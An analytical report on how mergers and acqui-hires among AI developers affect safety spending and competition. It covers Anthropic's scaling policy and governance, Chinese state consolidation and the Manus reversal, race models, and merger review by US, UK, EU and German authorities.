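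Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has changed more than once. In 2024 it allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), in effect since 2 April 2026, includes an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors". By then Anthropic had also made its promise to delay a dangerous model depend on having a significant lead. Under the policy, Anthropic publishes its risk reports with some redactions and aims to have outsiders review them, so readers could at least find out when it thinks a rival has changed the situation.

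These documents are all voluntary. Bova and colleagues note that there are no explicit consequences for a developer that goes back on policies like Anthropic's. A merger would create another way to escape earlier commitments, because the merged company could adopt the weaker of its two predecessors' policies.

#### Who would set a merged company's safety budget

Legal structures are harder to drop than policies. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh its stated purpose and the people it affects alongside its shareholders' profits. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company generally elects a majority of the board. The co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most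 shareholder matters.

Under Delaware law, most mergers need the approval of both the board and a majority of the votes. So a buyer of Anthropic would normally have to persuade the directors chosen by its trust as well as the founders, and either group could stop a sale it thought would damage safety. If Anthropic were the buyer, its structure could extend to the company it bought. Its duty to balance profit against the public benefit would not automatically bind the new owner if an ordinary corporation absorbed it.

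Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, is more skeptical of these protections. He reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust with the employees' support, and he thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. He also concludes that Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does, and that it plays down in the filing how much it is willing to pay for safety. The filing was written for prospective shareholders, which may explain its tone. The tone still matters for a merger, because any buyer would be dealing with investors who had bought shares on those terms.

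#### Compute that a merger could free

A merger that ends a duplicate training run frees chips, which the company could give to its safety team without taking any from customers. Gan examines when capability research is a good source of extra safety compute. Unlike taking chips from customers, taking them from capability research slows progress at the frontier. This gives safety researchers more time but also makes customers wait longer for better models. In the baseline, if chips can move freely to customers once the research is done, capability research becomes the better source when it uses more than about 64% of a lab's compute.

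Anthropic's research share of compute spending may be above the 64% threshold. At least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, up from at least 62% in 2025. These figures include free users and the company's own use of its models, so the research share could be below 64%. The threshold also changes a good deal when Gan varies the assumptions about how much research slows down with fewer chips or how customers value the service.

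Even if the chips should come from capability research, safety would have to compete with other uses for them. According to the registration statement, demand for Anthropic's compute has historically exceeded supply, and the company is "first and foremost a research lab". A merged company in that position could sell the freed capacity immediately or use it to train a larger model. Gan calculates the share a regulator would choose, but no regulator currently sets one. The White House Accord, for example, sets no amount of compute for safety.

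### What a proper study would need

There seems to be no study that links deals between AI developers to what they spend on safety. The obvious design is to compare the change in the share of compute a merged company uses for safety with the change at similar companies that didn't merge. The starting share should be that of the buyer and target combined, because using the buyer's alone can hide a cut. Suppose a buyer uses 4% of its 900 units of compute for safety, and its target uses 14% of its 100 units. Together they use 50 units for safety, or 5%. If the merged company uses 45 units, total safety work has fallen by a tenth, but the buyer's share appears to have risen from 4% to 4.5%.

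Anthropic's 6% figure covers only one week, which is too little data to detect a change after a merger. Suppose the true share rises from 6% to 7% and each weekly figure is typically off by two points. The difference between one week before the merger and one week after would have a standard error of 2.8 points, too large to detect the one-point rise. With a full year of weekly data before and after the merger, and errors that are unrelated from week to week, the standard error would fall to 0.4 points and the rise would probably be detectable.

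Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log all its workloads in a database, recording the chip time, type of work, user, model and data for each, and publish a summary. The records are meant for checking whether companies are slowing down, but they would also show what happened to safety work after a deal. Dean and Larsen think additional auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. That is accurate enough to detect the cut in their example, where capability research falls from 66% of compute to 20%. It may be too coarse for safety research, if that uses only a few percent of compute.

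The hardest part would be deciding what counts as safety research. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it more useful, and a company under pressure to look responsible could relabel some of its capability work as safety. Gan tests how much this overlap matters by asking what a regulator would most want to know before fixing the compute shares. In one version of the model, learning whether safety work also advances capability removes a worst-case loss of 5.9 percentage points in the probability of catastrophe, while learning whether safety research is unproductive doesn't reduce that loss at all. Defining safety research well might therefore do more to make a study useful than measuring its quality precisely.

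Companies would also have to release the records. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk staff, and monitor figures such as the compute shares. If its rivals did the same, researchers would have a baseline before the next large deal. Without one, a merged company could choose its own starting figure after the deal, and nobody outside could check it.

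## State-directed consolidation in China

The Chinese state has not merged any of the country's leading model developers. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot all train large models under separate control. *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* (The Information) reports that three well-known companies from other parts of the technology industry, which it likens to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash, have started building large language models from scratch. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) calls the domestic competition brutal.

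The state does merge companies it owns. When a new agency took charge of the central government's largest firms in 2003, there were 196 of them. There are now 100, mostly because the agency has merged so many. The hundredth, China National Data Group, opened in October 2026 and will supply training data to AI developers and other customers, according to Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026). But the leading model developers are mostly private, and some, such as Alibaba, have shareholders all over the world, so ordering them to merge would be a much more drastic step.

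### What the state does instead

The Chinese government supports AI developers with money, computing capacity and guaranteed demand, and controls who may buy them, rather than merging them. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, calls this approach "managed pluralism".

DeepSeek's latest funding round valued the company at about 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion), and the investors included two state-owned telecom companies, China Mobile and China Telecom, according to Yicai's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. They hold their shares through a partnership that owns 17.3% of DeepSeek. China Mobile contributed about 7.7% of the partnership's money, so its stake from this round is only about 1.3%. That gives it little formal control, though a state-owned shareholder may have more influence than its votes alone provide.

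The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reports that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions are investing in DeepSeek. If anything, their investment makes consolidation less likely, because a developer that can raise nearly $16 billion does not need to sell itself to a larger one.

Computing centres come closer to consolidation. In July 2026, officials and engineers presented a plan to combine the country's computing resources into a single national grid that customers could use as easily as switching on a light. China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026) describes it as a decades-long project. Xinhua's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026) reports that new guidelines from the central authorities also call for a national computing network.

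A grid like this shares capacity among many customers without merging them. But if its operators reserved a large block of chips for one developer, they would concentrate compute about as effectively as a merger would, though there is no sign of this so far. Training a frontier model across distant data centres is also difficult, so the grid will probably be more useful at first for running models and for small training jobs.

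The state also steers demand. It has banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres, according to Blockport's *China Orders Meta to Unwind $2B Manus Deal*. The ban guarantees customers for Chinese chip makers, but it probably leaves developers that rent from those centres with weaker chips for now.

State involvement can also move chip firms further apart. DIGITIMES reported in *YMTC Holdings exits XMC as state-backed Optics Valley investor takes control* (2026) that the parent of the memory-chip maker YMTC agreed to sell its 39% stake in another chip maker, XMC, to a state-backed investor in Wuhan.

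### Hygon and Sugon

The Chinese government encourages mergers in chips and chip-making equipment, and Piotech's attempt to buy Wuxi Shangji is one result. But the largest merger planned so far in Chinese computing collapsed.

Hygon designs processors and AI chips, and Dawning Information Industry, usually called Sugon, builds servers. Sugon had incubated Hygon as a start-up and was still its largest shareholder when the two companies announced in May 2025 that they would merge. The United States had put both on a trade blacklist in 2019. Yicai's *Chipmaker Hygon to Merge With Top Shareholder Dawning Amid China’s M&A Push* pointed out that new rules were encouraging listed companies to merge at the time. Nothing on record suggests that the state ordered the deal.

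Hygon offered 0.5525 of its own shares for each Sugon share, which valued Sugon at about 116 billion yuan ($16 billion), according to Caixin's *Chinese Chip Heavyweight Abandons Acquisition of Server Firm* (2025). Based on figures in Shine's *Hygon to acquire Sugon in US$16.2b share swap*, Sugon's 27.96% stake in Hygon was worth 88.5 billion yuan. About three quarters of the value Hygon was offering to buy was therefore a stake in Hygon itself, and the offer valued the rest of Sugon at a little over 27 billion yuan.

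This made the deal very sensitive to share prices. With the exchange ratio fixed, a 50% rise in Hygon's shares would also have raised the implied price of Sugon's other business by 50%, whether or not that business had improved. Both companies' share prices swung widely during the negotiations.

Hygon gave up its plan to merge with Sugon in December 2025, citing changes in the market and the complexity of the merger. Li, in *Hygon–Sugon mega merger collapses in China's compute sector*, dates the announcement to 9 December, while Caixin dates the exchange filing to the 10th. Other chip companies also abandoned deals despite official encouragement. By late December they had called off 11 of the 122 deals announced in China that year. Caixin's *China's Semiconductor M&A Spree Hits Snag on Valuation Clashes* (2025) attributes this to a widening gap between what listed buyers would pay and what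 private sellers wanted.

Hygon's revenue still rose 58% in the first nine months of 2026, though growth was slowing and its shares had fallen sharply, according to Li (2026), in *Hygon's revenue jumps 58% on AI chip demand*. Demand for Chinese AI chips would probably have lifted sales whether or not Hygon merged with Sugon. The merger would have joined a supplier with one of its main customers, so it would not have reduced the number of companies designing AI chips or training models.

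### Meta's purchase of Manus

China has been more forceful in preventing a merger. Meta agreed to pay more than $2 billion for Manus, which makes an AI agent that can carry out tasks such as coding an app or researching a market. A Chinese team founded Manus and later moved its headquarters to Singapore. Part of the company's technology coordinates several AI models, so Manus was a valuable application company rather than a frontier developer.

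| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | Meta acquires Manus, by Manus's own account |
| 8 January 2026 | China's commerce ministry announces an assessment of the deal |
| 27 April 2026 | The state planning commission's security review office prohibits the deal and orders the parties to undo it |
| By 12 June 2026 | Meta has cut its operational and data ties with Manus |
| August 2026 | Manus announces that it will be independent again |
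| October 2026 | Manus raises more than $500 million |

The January date comes from Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) reported the April order. *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reported the break in June, and *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (Cheng, 2026) reported Manus's return to independence.

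China reversed Meta's purchase of Manus after the deal had closed, though some accounts call the purchase "proposed". By April, Manus staff had moved into Meta's Singapore offices, according to Blockport. The order could separate the two companies, but Meta's engineers presumably kept whatever they had learned in the meantime.

The one-line order gave no reasons and, as ABC News' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* noted, did not name Meta. The law firm O'Melveny points out that it referred to the Manus "project" rather than a legal entity, perhaps to stress that moving the company abroad had made no difference.

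In *The Meta-Manus deal*, Zhou (2026), a lawyer in Beijing, gives the fullest explanation of China's likely reasons for blocking the deal. Zhou thinks the authorities wanted to keep technology, data and skilled staff from leaving, objected to the move to Singapore as a way around Chinese rules, and did not want to strengthen a large American competitor. These reasons are plausible but inferred. Deng reports in *Despite blocking Meta’s Manus deal, China says ‘door open’* that a spokesman for the planning commission later denied that the commission had ever told Chinese technology companies to refuse foreign investment.

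The rules behind the order cover full purchases, but also cases where a foreign investor holds less than half of a company's shares and can materially influence its decisions, staff, finances or technology. A deal like Meta's purchase of 49% of Scale AI could therefore be covered if the target were Chinese. Separate controls on technology exports might apply to a deal that consisted only of licences and job offers.

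Peng (2026) reports in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* that in October Manus was reopening its Beijing office and hiring heavily. So in the clearest case of Chinese intervention in an AI merger, the state broke up the merger and left one more well-funded independent company.

### The merger of the train makers

Train manufacturing is an example of what can happen when the Chinese state merges competitors. In 2000 the government split its national train maker into two companies, CNR and CSR, so that they would compete. They also competed abroad, underbidding each other for contracts. In 2015 the government merged them back together as CRRC, now the world's largest train maker.

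CRRC's best-known new product since then is the Fuxing high-speed train, which entered service in 2017. Engineers led by the national railway operator began the project in 2012, when the two makers were still separate, and one plant from each former company then built its own version. The two plants were still working separately at the end of 2024, when CRRC presented a prototype of a faster train from each. The merger ended the price war but left two separate engineering programmes. A state that merged two AI developers might also keep both programmes, and each would then still carry its own risk of an accident.

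Broader studies of state-owned firms give mixed results. *Grasp the Large, Let Go of the Small* (Hsieh and Song, 2015) covers the years from 1998 to 2007, when the government closed or sold many small state firms and merged large ones into industrial groups. State-owned firms caught up with private firms in output per worker but stayed well behind in output per unit of capital. The closures and mergers happened together, so these figures can't isolate the effect of the mergers.

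*From “Made in China” to “Innovated in China”* (Wei, Xie and Zhang, 2017) found that state-owned firms received more subsidies while private firms produced more innovation. The study compared types of owner rather than firms before and after a merger, but it suggests that a state-owned national AI laboratory could be less inventive than the private developers it replaced. But a state can give such a laboratory more chips than any private developer could buy, and chips may be what Chinese developers need most.

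### How far behind Chinese models are

Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that in early December 2026 the best Chinese model with downloadable weights, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, Epoch AI found a wider gap in cybersecurity, with open-weight models six to seven months behind. Neither estimate covers models that developers have not released.

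The size of the gap between Chinese and US models also depends on the measure. On Epoch AI's general index, Alibaba's best model in April 2026 was 12 points behind OpenAI's, or about a year of progress at the usual rate. The three-month figure for December comes from a different index and a different developer, so comparing the two figures doesn't show that the gap shrank.

Whatever the exact gap, Chinese developers reached this position without merging, so common ownership can't explain it. Competition is a more likely explanation. If five developers each had an independent 20% chance of finding an important new training method in a given year, the chance that at least one would succeed is 67%. Chinese developers also publish many of their models and methods, so separate companies can soon use each other's discoveries. Moonshot's Kimi K2, for instance, used a design very similar to DeepSeek's.

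Merging would have the clear advantage of pooling chips, since Chinese developers have fewer good ones than American developers and divide them among more companies. If an American leader has four units of compute and five Chinese developers have one each, the five together have slightly more than the leader. With the diminishing returns that Gan assumes in his race model, pooling would raise Chinese speed from half of the leader's to about 1.1 times the leader's. The true gain would be smaller, because each company needs some chips to serve customers and training one model on several makers' chips is difficult.

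There are other possible explanations for the small gap besides competition. Chinese developers can learn from what American developers publish, and American developers accuse them of training on the outputs of American models. Both would help Chinese developers catch up regardless of how many there were. American export controls make catching up harder. With so many influences, one can conclude only that having many developers has not kept China from staying close.

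### Safety work at Chinese developers

No Chinese developer seems to publish what it spends on safety, either in money or as a share of compute. There is no Chinese equivalent of even the one-week estimate for Anthropic.

Outside grades give a rough measure of developers' safety practices. In the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 index, Zhipu scored 1.12 out of 4, DeepSeek 1.02 and Alibaba's cloud division 0.98. These scores were close to those of xAI and Meta, and less than half of Anthropic's. The Chinese developers' grades may be too low, because they submit some safety assessments to the government without publishing them.

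Since 2023 China has required companies to assess many generative AI services before offering them to the public, and these assessments presumably cost money. A technical standard from 2024 calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and lists 31 risks. Most of these risks concern a model's output, including politically forbidden content, discrimination and violations of privacy. A developer could spend heavily on meeting the standard and still do little to find out whether its model could escape human control or help someone build a weapon.

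In 2026, the AI committee of the World Internet Conference, an international body founded by the Chinese state, visited companies including Huawei, Alibaba and Baidu. It reported that they had safety controls from training through to release, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Mobilizes Tech Champions to Standardize State-Managed Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). The review gave no amounts for safety spending. The companies visited were the committee's own members, so the favourable result isn't strong evidence.

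The lack of figures also makes it impossible to say whether a state-directed merger would raise safety spending in China. A government that controlled a single national developer could order it to test more, or just as easily to catch up with the United States.

### Whether American developers must combine because China can

Some Americans want their country to pool its AI efforts before China does. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence first. A merger of leading developers would be a private version of such a programme. Supporters of pooling argue that China can order its developers to combine whenever it likes, so America will fall behind unless its own developers combine too.

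China's record gives this little support so far. The state has helped its developers stay separate, and Hygon and Sugon couldn't complete a merger that official policy favoured. China could still change course, and the chip calculation above suggests it might gain from doing so. But American developers don't have to merge pre-emptively, because combining two companies with thousands of employees would be hard to hide. Hygon and Sugon pursued their merger publicly for more than six months. A secret project that took over chips without merging any companies should worry American planners more, because it would be harder to spot.

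The United States also leads while its developers remain separate. To protect that lead, it could tighten export controls or better secure models against theft, and neither would require a merger.

Opponents reply that a merger on one side will make the other side race harder. There is some evidence for this from train makers. In 2017, Siemens of Germany and Alstom of France agreed to combine their rail businesses, partly to compete with China's newly merged CRRC. The European Commission blocked the deal in 2019 because it would have reduced competition in Europe, and the Commission did not expect CRRC to become a strong competitor there in high-speed trains any time soon.

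AI developers could end up in the same position with more at stake. In Armstrong's race, the leader's safety depends on its lead. If two American developers have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, two Chinese developers have 0.7 and 0.6, and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 80%. If the Americans merge without gaining capability, their lead over the next developer doubles to 0.2 and the chance falls to 60%. If the Chinese developers respond by merging and gain 0.1 in capability, the lead shrinks back to 0.1 and the chance returns to 80%. If the two mergers also raise enmity to 0.8, the chance rises to 88%, which is higher than before either merger.

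This reply isn't decisive either. If the American merger also added 0.1 to capability, and enmity stayed at 0.5, the chance of disaster would be 60% even after the Chinese response, still an improvement. China also might not respond with a merger. When Meta bought Manus, China undid the purchase but did not merge its own developers. However, Manus was a small company, and a merger of two leading American developers would be a much greater provocation.

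## How competition authorities have treated AI deals

In the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, the usual check on a deal is merger review, which exists to protect competition. No authority there seems to have blocked a deal between AI developers. Several of the largest deals never went through an ordinary review, because the buyer paid for a licence and hired the staff instead of buying the company. China undid Meta's purchase of Manus, but under its foreign-investment rules.

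### What triggers a review

In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department before they close a large acquisition of voting securities, assets or non-corporate interests (Lindsay, Stilson and colleagues, 2026). They must then wait, usually 30 days, while officials decide whether to look more closely. The minimum deal size is $133.9 million in 2026 (Bloomberg, *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws*, 2026). For deals of up to $535.5 million, whether companies must notify also depends on their size (JD Supra, *FTC Announces 2026 Thresholds for Hart-Scott-Rodino Premerger Filings and Fees*).

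A high price therefore triggers a filing only if the buyer also acquires something on the list. The FTC office that handles these filings has consistently held that a non-exclusive licence is not an asset, according to ICLE, a research centre in Oregon that opposes wider filing rules. Hiring people isn't on the list either. So Microsoft arguably had nothing to report after its deal with Inflection.

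The agencies can still act against an unreported deal. Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits acquisitions of any size that may substantially lessen competition. A separate rule, which Warren and colleagues quote in their letter to the agencies, requires officials to judge a transaction by its substance and disregard any device that companies use to avoid filing.

In the UK, companies can mostly choose whether to notify the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) of a deal, and the CMA can open a review on its own initiative. Under the rules it applied in 2024, it could review a deal only if two "enterprises" came under common ownership or control. The target also needed enough UK turnover, or the two together had to supply at least 25% of some product, with the deal adding to that share. The lowest level of control that counts is "material influence" over a company's commercial policy, as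 the law firm Weil explains, so a minority stake or a supply contract can be enough.

The European Commission reviews deals that change who controls a business if the companies' revenues are high enough. A start-up with hardly any sales usually falls below the threshold. National authorities can refer smaller deals to the Commission, but in September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that they can do this only if their own law lets them review the deal.

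### Four authorities and one hiring round

Microsoft's deal with Inflection tested all of these rules at once.

| Authority | Did the deal count as a merger? | Could the authority review it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: CMA | Yes | Yes, because of Microsoft's share of chatbot use | Cleared, September 2024 |
| EU: European Commission | Yes | No, revenue too low and referrals withdrawn | No decision, September 2024 |
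| Germany: Bundeskartellamt | Yes | No, too few users in Germany | Proceedings ended, November 2024 |
| US: FTC | No public finding | Opened an investigation in 2024 | None announced |

The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) gives the fullest reasoning. Microsoft argued that it had obtained only "factors of production", as any employer does when it recruits. Each employee had resigned and accepted a separate offer, no offer depended on anyone else's acceptance, and Inflection still owned its technology and its chatbot, Pi.

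The CMA applied a test from a UK Supreme Court case about the ferry operator SeaFrance. It asked whether Microsoft had gained more than it could have by hiring people and buying assets separately, and whether the extra value came from those people and assets having worked together before. It found that Microsoft had gained a team with established projects and shared know-how, which continued to develop consumer AI broadly as Inflection had planned. Microsoft had also paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claims over the hiring, and made its job offers only after they agreed. The CMA concluded that the core team and its know-how would have been an enterprise even without the licence.

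In applying the 25% test, the CMA counted ChatGPT as part of Microsoft's business because it considered that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI through its investment. On that basis, Microsoft and Inflection together had 60–70% of UK visits to a selection of chatbots, of which Inflection contributed at most 5 percentage points. A purchase by a company without a popular chatbot would probably not have met the test, even if that company was trying harder than Microsoft to catch up with the leaders.

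The CMA then cleared the deal. Pi had few users and had struggled to keep them, and rivals could easily copy its features if customers came to value them. Inflection's service for businesses was at an early stage. The CMA had read internal documents from both companies, so its view that Inflection would have faced serious difficulties is better evidence than most guesses about how the start-up might have fared. But it also found that Pi was broadly comparable to many competitors in general intelligence and accuracy, so a developer can be technically close to its rivals while putting little commercial pressure on them.

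The Commission agreed that the deal was a merger, calling it "a structural change in the market", according to Legal Era. Seven EU countries had asked it to investigate, but they withdrew their requests after the court ruling, according to a Commission statement quoted by TipRanks.

Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, can review a deal worth more than €400 million if the target has substantial operations in the country, even if the target is a start-up with little revenue. In *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024), the authority called Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff a de facto takeover, but it could not review the deal because Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had too few German users. According to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog (2025), the authority had until shortly before then not thought that merger law let it deal with such cases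 at all.

So all three European authorities were willing to treat hiring a start-up's team and licensing its technology as a merger. Two of them could not review the deal because Inflection had little presence in their markets, but they might be able to review a similar deal involving a start-up with more customers there. In August 2025, the outgoing head of the Commission's competition department reportedly said that the Commission was encouraging countries to refer acqui-hires below the EU thresholds, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026).

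Partnerships have been harder to fit into the British merger test. The CMA found that Microsoft had no material influence over Mistral. In March 2025, it ended its long inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI after finding that Microsoft's influence had not grown into control. The law firm Macfarlanes notes that the companies changed important parts of their partnership during the inquiry, possibly in response to it, so an investigation may affect a deal even if the authority cannot block it.

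### The American agencies change their tone

In the US, the FTC began with a study, using compulsory orders to examine Microsoft's $13.75 billion investment in OpenAI and the investments by Amazon ($8 billion) and Google ($2.55 billion) in Anthropic. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes how the developers agreed to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services. The investors received shares, some rights to revenue and, to varying degrees, consultation rights and exclusivity. They also had access to sensitive technical and financial information, which FTC staff thought the investors might use to build competing models. If so, a minority stake could help an investor that was behind in AI catch up without a merger.

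The FTC staff drew no conclusion about whether the partnerships were legal. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, voted to publish the report but objected to its section on possible risks. In his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), he called that section speculation and warned against rushing to regulate AI. He also wanted the FTC to make sure the largest technology companies did not control AI developers in order to blunt competition.

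A year later, as chairman, Ferguson announced that the FTC was beginning to examine whether companies used acqui-hires to get around merger review, as reported in Bloomberg's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026). He rejected a single rule for all such deals but thought the agency might need to issue guidance. Commissioner Mark Meador worried about talent hoarding, which he called "buy and kill, but for ultra-skilled labor", according to WilmerHale.

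On 4 February 2026, Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal asked the FTC and the Justice Department to block or reverse Meta's deal with Scale AI, Google's with Windsurf and Nvidia's with Groq if the deals broke the law. They noted that the FTC had earlier looked into Microsoft's deal with Inflection and, informally, Amazon's with Adept, and that the Justice Department was investigating Google's with Character.AI. None of these earlier inquiries seems to have led to a public challenge.

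In March, a senior FTC official went further than Ferguson and argued that reverse acqui-hires clearly involve acquiring assets (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Official Says 'Reverse Acquihires' Come With 'Risk'*). In the same speech, the official said companies that don't report these deals could be breaking the law (Kowarski, 2026, *Reverse acqui-hires may require US notification, FTC official warns*).

The law is probably less clear than that. The same month, the two agencies asked the public whether they should change the filing rules to cover acqui-hires and some non-exclusive licences. The FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026) describes unreported deals that leave a start-up "intact but not competitively viable". The agencies would have less reason to consider new rules if the existing ones plainly covered these deals.

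Comments closed on 26 May 2026. Any new rule would have to overcome a recent court defeat. In February, a federal judge in Texas struck down the agencies' expanded filing form because they had not shown that its benefits outweighed its costs. The FTC has appealed, but in March it failed to get the ruling suspended, so companies can use the old form again.

#### Nvidia, Groq and Hugging Face

Nvidia's deal with Groq is the case most likely to test the American rules. The Justice Department began examining it soon after it was announced in December 2025 and later sent Nvidia a formal request for information. According to PYMNTS's *US Justice Department Examines Nvidia's $17 Billion Groq Deal* (2026), which draws on reports by Reuters and the *New York Times*, officials had reached no conclusion by September, and they might impose a fine but were unlikely to try to reverse the deal. Most other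 reports put the price at $20 billion. According to the Free Press Journal, Nvidia argues that the law protects the right of inventors and workers to pursue new ventures.

A fine alone would hardly deter a company of Nvidia's size. The maximum penalty for failing to file was $53,088 a day in 2025, so a full year of violation would cost about $19 million, or 0.1% of the $20 billion price. A requirement to file similar deals in future would matter more, because Nvidia would then have to wait before it could use what it had bought.

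Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy all of Hugging Face, the main website where developers share open AI models, for about $12.93 billion, according to Law360's *Nvidia Buying Open-Source AI Firm Hugging Face For $12.9B*. Stan (2026) reports in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* that by late October the Justice Department was asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI". Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open. It expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, so officials can question the deal while the companies are still separate.

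These questions accompany a broader investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden. Officials are also asking whether Nvidia offered more chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors, according to 鲍, in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*. If they found that it did, they could try to stop the practice under other parts of competition law, even if they left the Groq deal in place.

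### Can a company acquire people?

The American dispute is about whether a hired team is something a company can acquire. ICLE argues that it isn't, because the Clayton Act states that human labour is not a commodity and because an employer can't transfer a worker's contract without the worker's consent. Microsoft made much the same argument in Britain.

The argument is convincing for ordinary recruitment. It is weaker when the new employer also pays the old employer's investors hundreds of millions of dollars, since the workers could have changed jobs without that payment. Even ICLE accepts that the agencies can challenge a deal under Section 7 if a supposedly non-exclusive licence is exclusive in practice, or if the deal ends the start-up's role as a competitor. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether companies must report such deals beforehand, and less about whether the agencies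 may ever challenge them.

#### Harm to products that don't exist yet

If a court accepts that a deal is an acquisition, officials must still show that it would probably harm competition, which can be hard when a start-up has nothing on sale. NAAG sees a useful precedent in the case over Illumina's purchase of Grail, which makes tests that detect many cancers early. Only one company had begun to sell such a test, but several others were developing them. In 2023, an appeals court accepted that these companies already competed in research and development.

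Frontier developers compete in a similar way before they release their models. An authority could therefore object to a merger that ended one of two promising research programmes, even if neither had yet produced a product. It would need evidence about each programme's researchers, chips and plans, and about whether the start-up being bought could have paid for its next training run.

Waiting to see a deal's effects can make the case against it harder to prove. The FTC lost its challenge to Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, which it brought years after they closed, partly because the market had changed so much by then. In an email the FTC quoted, Mark Zuckerberg wrote of buying such companies that "what we're really buying is time". A competition authority would see that as evidence of harm, but in Armstrong's race model, more time lets the leader take more precautions.

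#### What officials can do once a team has moved

An authority can order a company to sell a factory or a block of shares, but it can't order researchers to go back to their old employer. Many would refuse to return, and the start-up might no longer have the money or chips to employ them. Authorities could still make a buyer sell a minority stake, such as Meta's in Scale AI, or stop it from enforcing contracts that keep its new staff from leaving. They could also require the buyer to share the technology with rivals, though this would add little in Groq's case because Groq can already license its designs to anyone.

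The speed of a review therefore matters more than usual. The CMA decided the Inflection case five and a half months after the deal, and Nvidia announced a processor with Groq's technology only 12 weeks after its deal. If an authority had found serious harm in either case, the team would already have been working on the buyer's products.

### Reasons to leave these deals alone

Many start-ups never become strong competitors, and their investors count on recovering some money by selling the team. Suppose a start-up costs $100 million and has a 10% chance of being worth $700 million. Without a buyer if it fails, investors can expect only $70 million and won't fund it. If a large company would pay $50 million for the team after a failure, the expected return rises to $115 million. Blocking that sale would protect no competitor, and it might prevent the next start-up from being founded.

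NAAG points out that a licence can bring a technology to market sooner and that researchers who change jobs can spread good ideas. ICLE adds that reporting requirements burden every company, though few deals cause concern. In fiscal year 2024, American companies reported 2,031 transactions and the agencies challenged 34 of them, or 1.7%.

That figure also weakens the argument about exits, since a start-up that had to report its sale would very probably be able to complete it. Delay could still be a problem, especially for a company whose only valuable asset is its staff, who may leave for other employers during a long review.

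Investors are drawn to start-ups that can easily be sold, so a permissive merger policy might lead to more developers as well as more takeovers, and a strict one might reduce both. It is hard to say which effect would matter more at the frontier, because few start-ups can afford frontier training.

### Whether safety can count

Merger law protects quality as well as low prices, so in principle it can protect safety. If two developers compete for customers such as hospitals and banks by testing their models more thoroughly, a merger could weaken their reason to keep doing so, and an authority could treat this as harm. But the law would protect only the safety that customers care about when they choose a product. Customers who want help with spreadsheets, for example, don't get a worse product because the model could also help somebody build a biological weapon. In its summary of the Inflection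 case, the CMA compared chatbots on intelligence, accuracy and emotional skill, and did not discuss safety.

Companies could also claim safety as a benefit of merging. American agencies generally accept such a claim only if the companies can prove the benefit, could not achieve it without merging, and would not achieve it by reducing competition. Pooled testing would be hard to justify under the second condition, because rivals can share tests without merging. A larger safety budget would be hard to prove while developers publish so little about their spending. A slower race would fail the last condition because it would result from reduced competition.

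In a 1963 case about two Philadelphia banks, the Supreme Court held that broader social or economic benefits cannot justify a merger that substantially lessens competition.

As a result, American merger law tends to be strictest about a merger between the leader and the runner-up, the one that looks safest in Armstrong's race. Officials often measure concentration with an index, the sum of the squares of each company's percentage market share. If five developers have shares of 40%, 30%, 20%, 5% and 5%, the index is 2,950. A merger of the largest two would raise it by 2,400, and a merger of the smallest two would raise it by 50. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, officials presume harm when a merger raises the index by more than 100 to a level above 1,800, so only the first merger would trigger the presumption.

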